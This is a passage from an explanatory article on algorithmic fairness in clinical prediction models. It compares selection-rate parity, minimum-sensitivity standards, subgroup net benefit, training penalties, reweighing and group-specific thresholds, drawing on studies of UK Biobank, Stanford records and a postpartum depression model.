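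Mittelstadt and his co-authors would replace equality with a minimum standard that a model must meet for every group, an idea that Matos and colleagues also support. A minimum protects the better-served group, but it can still set the wrong target for the other. If the hospital required a sensitivity of at least 75% in each group, B would keep its scans and A would need 1,400 more, all for patients at 8% risk. If the records are correct, those scans would do A's patients more harm than good, as parity at 35% would.

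Correcting the outcome the model predicts avoids the problem, because the model then identifies patients the old records missed. The 2026 paper *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* applies this to the care management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. It argues that the developer should have checked what predicted cost measured, and for whom, before any hospital used the algorithm.

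### Subgroup net benefit

Net benefit is useful for comparing rules within one group but misleading for comparing groups. A hospital that scans nobody has a net benefit of 0 in both A and B, although B then has more untreated disease. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add each group's starting position:

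subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + treatment effect × net benefit

The treatment effect is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. A score of 1 means the outcome doesn't burden the group at all, and a score of 0 means everyone in the group has the outcome and nobody gets treatment.

Suppose that early treatment prevents half of the harm from the disease in the example. Without early treatment, the scores per 100 patients are 92.8 for A and 87.2 for B, a gap of 5.6. Using one threshold for everyone raises the scores to 94.2 and 90.8 and narrows the gap to 3.4. The gap is 4.2 if both groups have a 19% selection rate, and 4.5 if B's rate is cut to 15%. So the single threshold, which gives the groups unequal selection rates, reduces health inequality more than either of these kinds of parity. Raising A's rate to 35% narrows the gap to 3.2, but only because A's score falls.

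Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their model estimated people's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer anyone with a risk of 15% or more to a diet and exercise programme. They assumed that the programme prevents 58% of cases.

| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people | Nobody referred | Model that uses ethnicity |
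|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Other ethnicity | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian participants narrowed by 48 points (95% interval 32 to 66). The researchers also tested a version without ethnicity. It underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other groups, and Asian participants lost 32 of the 55 points they had gained.

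They compared both with a policy that picks 5% of people at random, which gives every group the same selection rate. This policy also narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants by 25 points, but it did so by levelling down, leaving both groups worse off than if doctors had referred nobody.

The gains are small compared with the original gaps, and they are estimates because no participants were actually referred to anything. Only 2.1% of participants, about 10,000 people, were Asian. In every version of the model, high predicted risks were too high and low predicted risks were too low for the three minority groups.

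In a second test, the researchers used the model to select people for lung cancer screening and compared results across five levels of neighbourhood deprivation. With no limit on scans, just under 5% of participants would have been screened, and the most deprived fifth gained the most. When the researchers allowed scans for only 3% or 1% of people, they had to choose between the highest total benefit and a better result for the most deprived fifth. Lowering the threshold for that fifth reduced total benefit very little. When two options have nearly equal total benefit, a hospital can choose the one that favours the group in worse health. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest that decision-makers look at the whole range of options before they choose.

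### Penalties tested on health records

The running example has four risk levels and a perfectly calibrated model. Real records are messier, so the losses could be larger or smaller. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained models on 198,644 patients of Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million patients in an American insurance database, and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. The researchers combined the datasets and outcomes with three traits (sex, age, and race and ethnicity) to make 25 test cases, and tried six penalties at ten strengths in each. Two penalties pushed towards selection-rate parity and the other four towards equal error rates or equal sensitivity.

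Accuracy within groups fell in nearly every case. Penalties for unequal error rates lowered it steadily as λ rose. Penalties for unequal selection rates had more varied effects and sometimes barely reduced it. In one case they seemed to improve it. The original readmission model ranked a Black patient who would return above a Black patient who would not 66% of the time, and the penalty raised this to 69%.

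That improvement is weak evidence because it is based on roughly 45 readmissions. The Stanford data included 7,813 Black patients, 5.8% of whom were readmitted within 30 days, and the researchers tested on a tenth of the data. They also say their penalties may exaggerate the losses compared with methods that set a fixed limit on the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues (2022) measured net benefit, not just accuracy. They used insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 to predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years, and judged the models at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds that American guidelines used for statins. They penalised unequal error rates rather than unequal selection rates, but both penalties work by pulling the groups' predicted risks together.

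Strong penalties reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group, mostly because of poor calibration. As the penalty grew, predictions bunched around the average risk, so the model overestimated risk for healthier patients and underestimated it for sicker ones. When the researchers moved the thresholds to correct for this, they recovered most of the lost benefit, but the error rates became at least as unequal as they had been without a penalty, because much of the apparent fairness had come from wrong predictions.

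Weak penalties sometimes looked harmless or slightly beneficial because the original model overestimated risk a little and the penalty happened to correct that. Recalibrating the original model did at least as well. The researchers conclude that developers should aim for good, calibrated predictions in every group, but they limit this conclusion to cases where the records are equally accurate for all groups and nothing restricts the choice of threshold. Neither condition held for the care management algorithm, because places in the program were scarce and the outcome it predicted understated Black patients' illness.

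### A postpartum depression model before launch

Liu and colleagues faced this choice when a New York medical centre planned to use their model to flag women at risk of depression after giving birth and to suggest patient education, a social work referral or lifestyle counselling. A health system review panel asked whether the model should use race. The researchers tested the original model and five alternatives at a 30% threshold, on births at the centre in 2019 and 2020 and on records from a wider research network.

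| Version | Sensitivity, 2019 | Selection-rate ratio, 2019 | Ratio, 2020 | Ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 95% | 0.403 | 0.599 | 0.931 |
| Race inputs set to zero | 96% | 0.619 | 0.805 | 1.025 |
| Retrained without race | 94% | 0.490 | 0.735 | 1.027 |
| Reweighed, recorded prevalence | 66% | 0.490 | 0.774 | 1.345 |
| Reweighed, published prevalence | 71% | 0.499 | 0.795 | 1.083 |
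| Race removed and reweighed, published prevalence | 72% | 0.471 | 0.749 | 1.014 |

Each ratio is the selection rate for non-white patients divided by the rate for white patients. No version of the model reached 0.8 in the 2019 data. In the network, where recorded depression was equally common in both groups, the original model already passed, and one kind of reweighing raised the ratio past parity to 1.345. The same correction can therefore range from too weak to too strong depending on the hospital.

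The team chose the model it had retrained without race. That model missed about 47 of the 788 recorded cases in 2019, while the three reweighed versions missed between 221 and 268. Reviewers also doubted that clinicians would know what to do with race as a leading reason for a flag. By contrast, Park and colleagues found that reweighing did better than removing race in insurance records.

Reweighing probably looks worse here than it is. All the versions ranked patients about equally well, so the reweighed ones mainly predicted lower risks, and a lower threshold would have recovered many of the missed cases. A lower threshold would also suit the purpose better, because a 30% threshold treats a missed case as only 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary offer of help, and Liu and colleagues describe the help as nearly harmless. They chose the range from 30% to 50% partly because net benefit was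 higher at some thresholds than at others. But net benefit weighs unnecessary offers differently at each threshold, so comparing it across thresholds does not show which threshold is better.

The chosen model's ratio of 0.490 in 2019 is almost the same as the ratio of recorded depression, 0.476. If those records are right, the model flags each group roughly in proportion to its need. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may instead miss more depression in non-white patients, in which case the model will continue to miss it. Because they suspected that the centre's recorded rates reflected treatment more than illness, they used a published prevalence of one in seven in two of the reweighed versions.

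### Group-specific thresholds in hospitals and in law

In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) tested separate thresholds for two models at New York hospitals that treat patients regardless of their ability to pay. They set thresholds by race and ethnicity for an asthma model and by type of insurance for a readmission model. They aimed for equal sensitivity and decided beforehand that success meant sensitivity gaps under 5 percentage points, a loss of accuracy under 10%, and a change of less than 20% in the number of alerts. The separate thresholds met all three conditions, but another method, which reclassified patients close to the threshold according to their group, did not.

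In the running example, the limit on alerts would rule out two of the three ways to reach parity. Cutting B's selection rate to 15% reduces the number of scans by 21%, and raising A's to 35% increases it by 84%. Only dividing the 1,900 scans so that both groups have the same rate would meet the limit, and that makes both groups worse off if the records are right.

Separate thresholds also use a patient's group when the decision is made, which makes them the most open to legal challenge of the three methods. In hiring, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. No equally explicit rule covers clinical models, but hospitals that take federal money fall under Title VI, the law under which the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against Harvard's use of race in admissions. A patient in B who had a 20% risk and no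 scan could point to a patient in A with the same risk who got one. Reweighing and training penalties use the group only during training, and if the finished model has no group input, it gives two patients with the same data the same risk. This is probably easier to defend, though a court could still ask why the developers shifted the predictions.

### Effects on care

These experiments applied models to old records and estimated what would have happened. None of them followed patients to see whether equal selection rates improved their health.

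Later work has begun to measure the care patients receive, but not the effect of equalising selection rates. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, a trade-press summary, reports on a hospital warning system whose sensitivity was similar across groups. After the system went live, staff monitored high-risk patients more consistently and recorded homeless patients' wishes about resuscitation much more often. The evaluation found no differences between groups in deaths or transfers to intensive care. The hospital did not try different thresholds, so the evaluation cannot show what effect they would have had.

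Care can also remain unequal when the model flags each group at the same rate. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that enrolment in a care programme depends on whether staff can reach patients, whether patients trust them, and whether they share a language. If the hospital flagged 19% of each group, its report on the model would show parity. But if 60% of A's flagged patients and 90% of B's came for their scans, the hospital would scan 11% of A and 17% of B.
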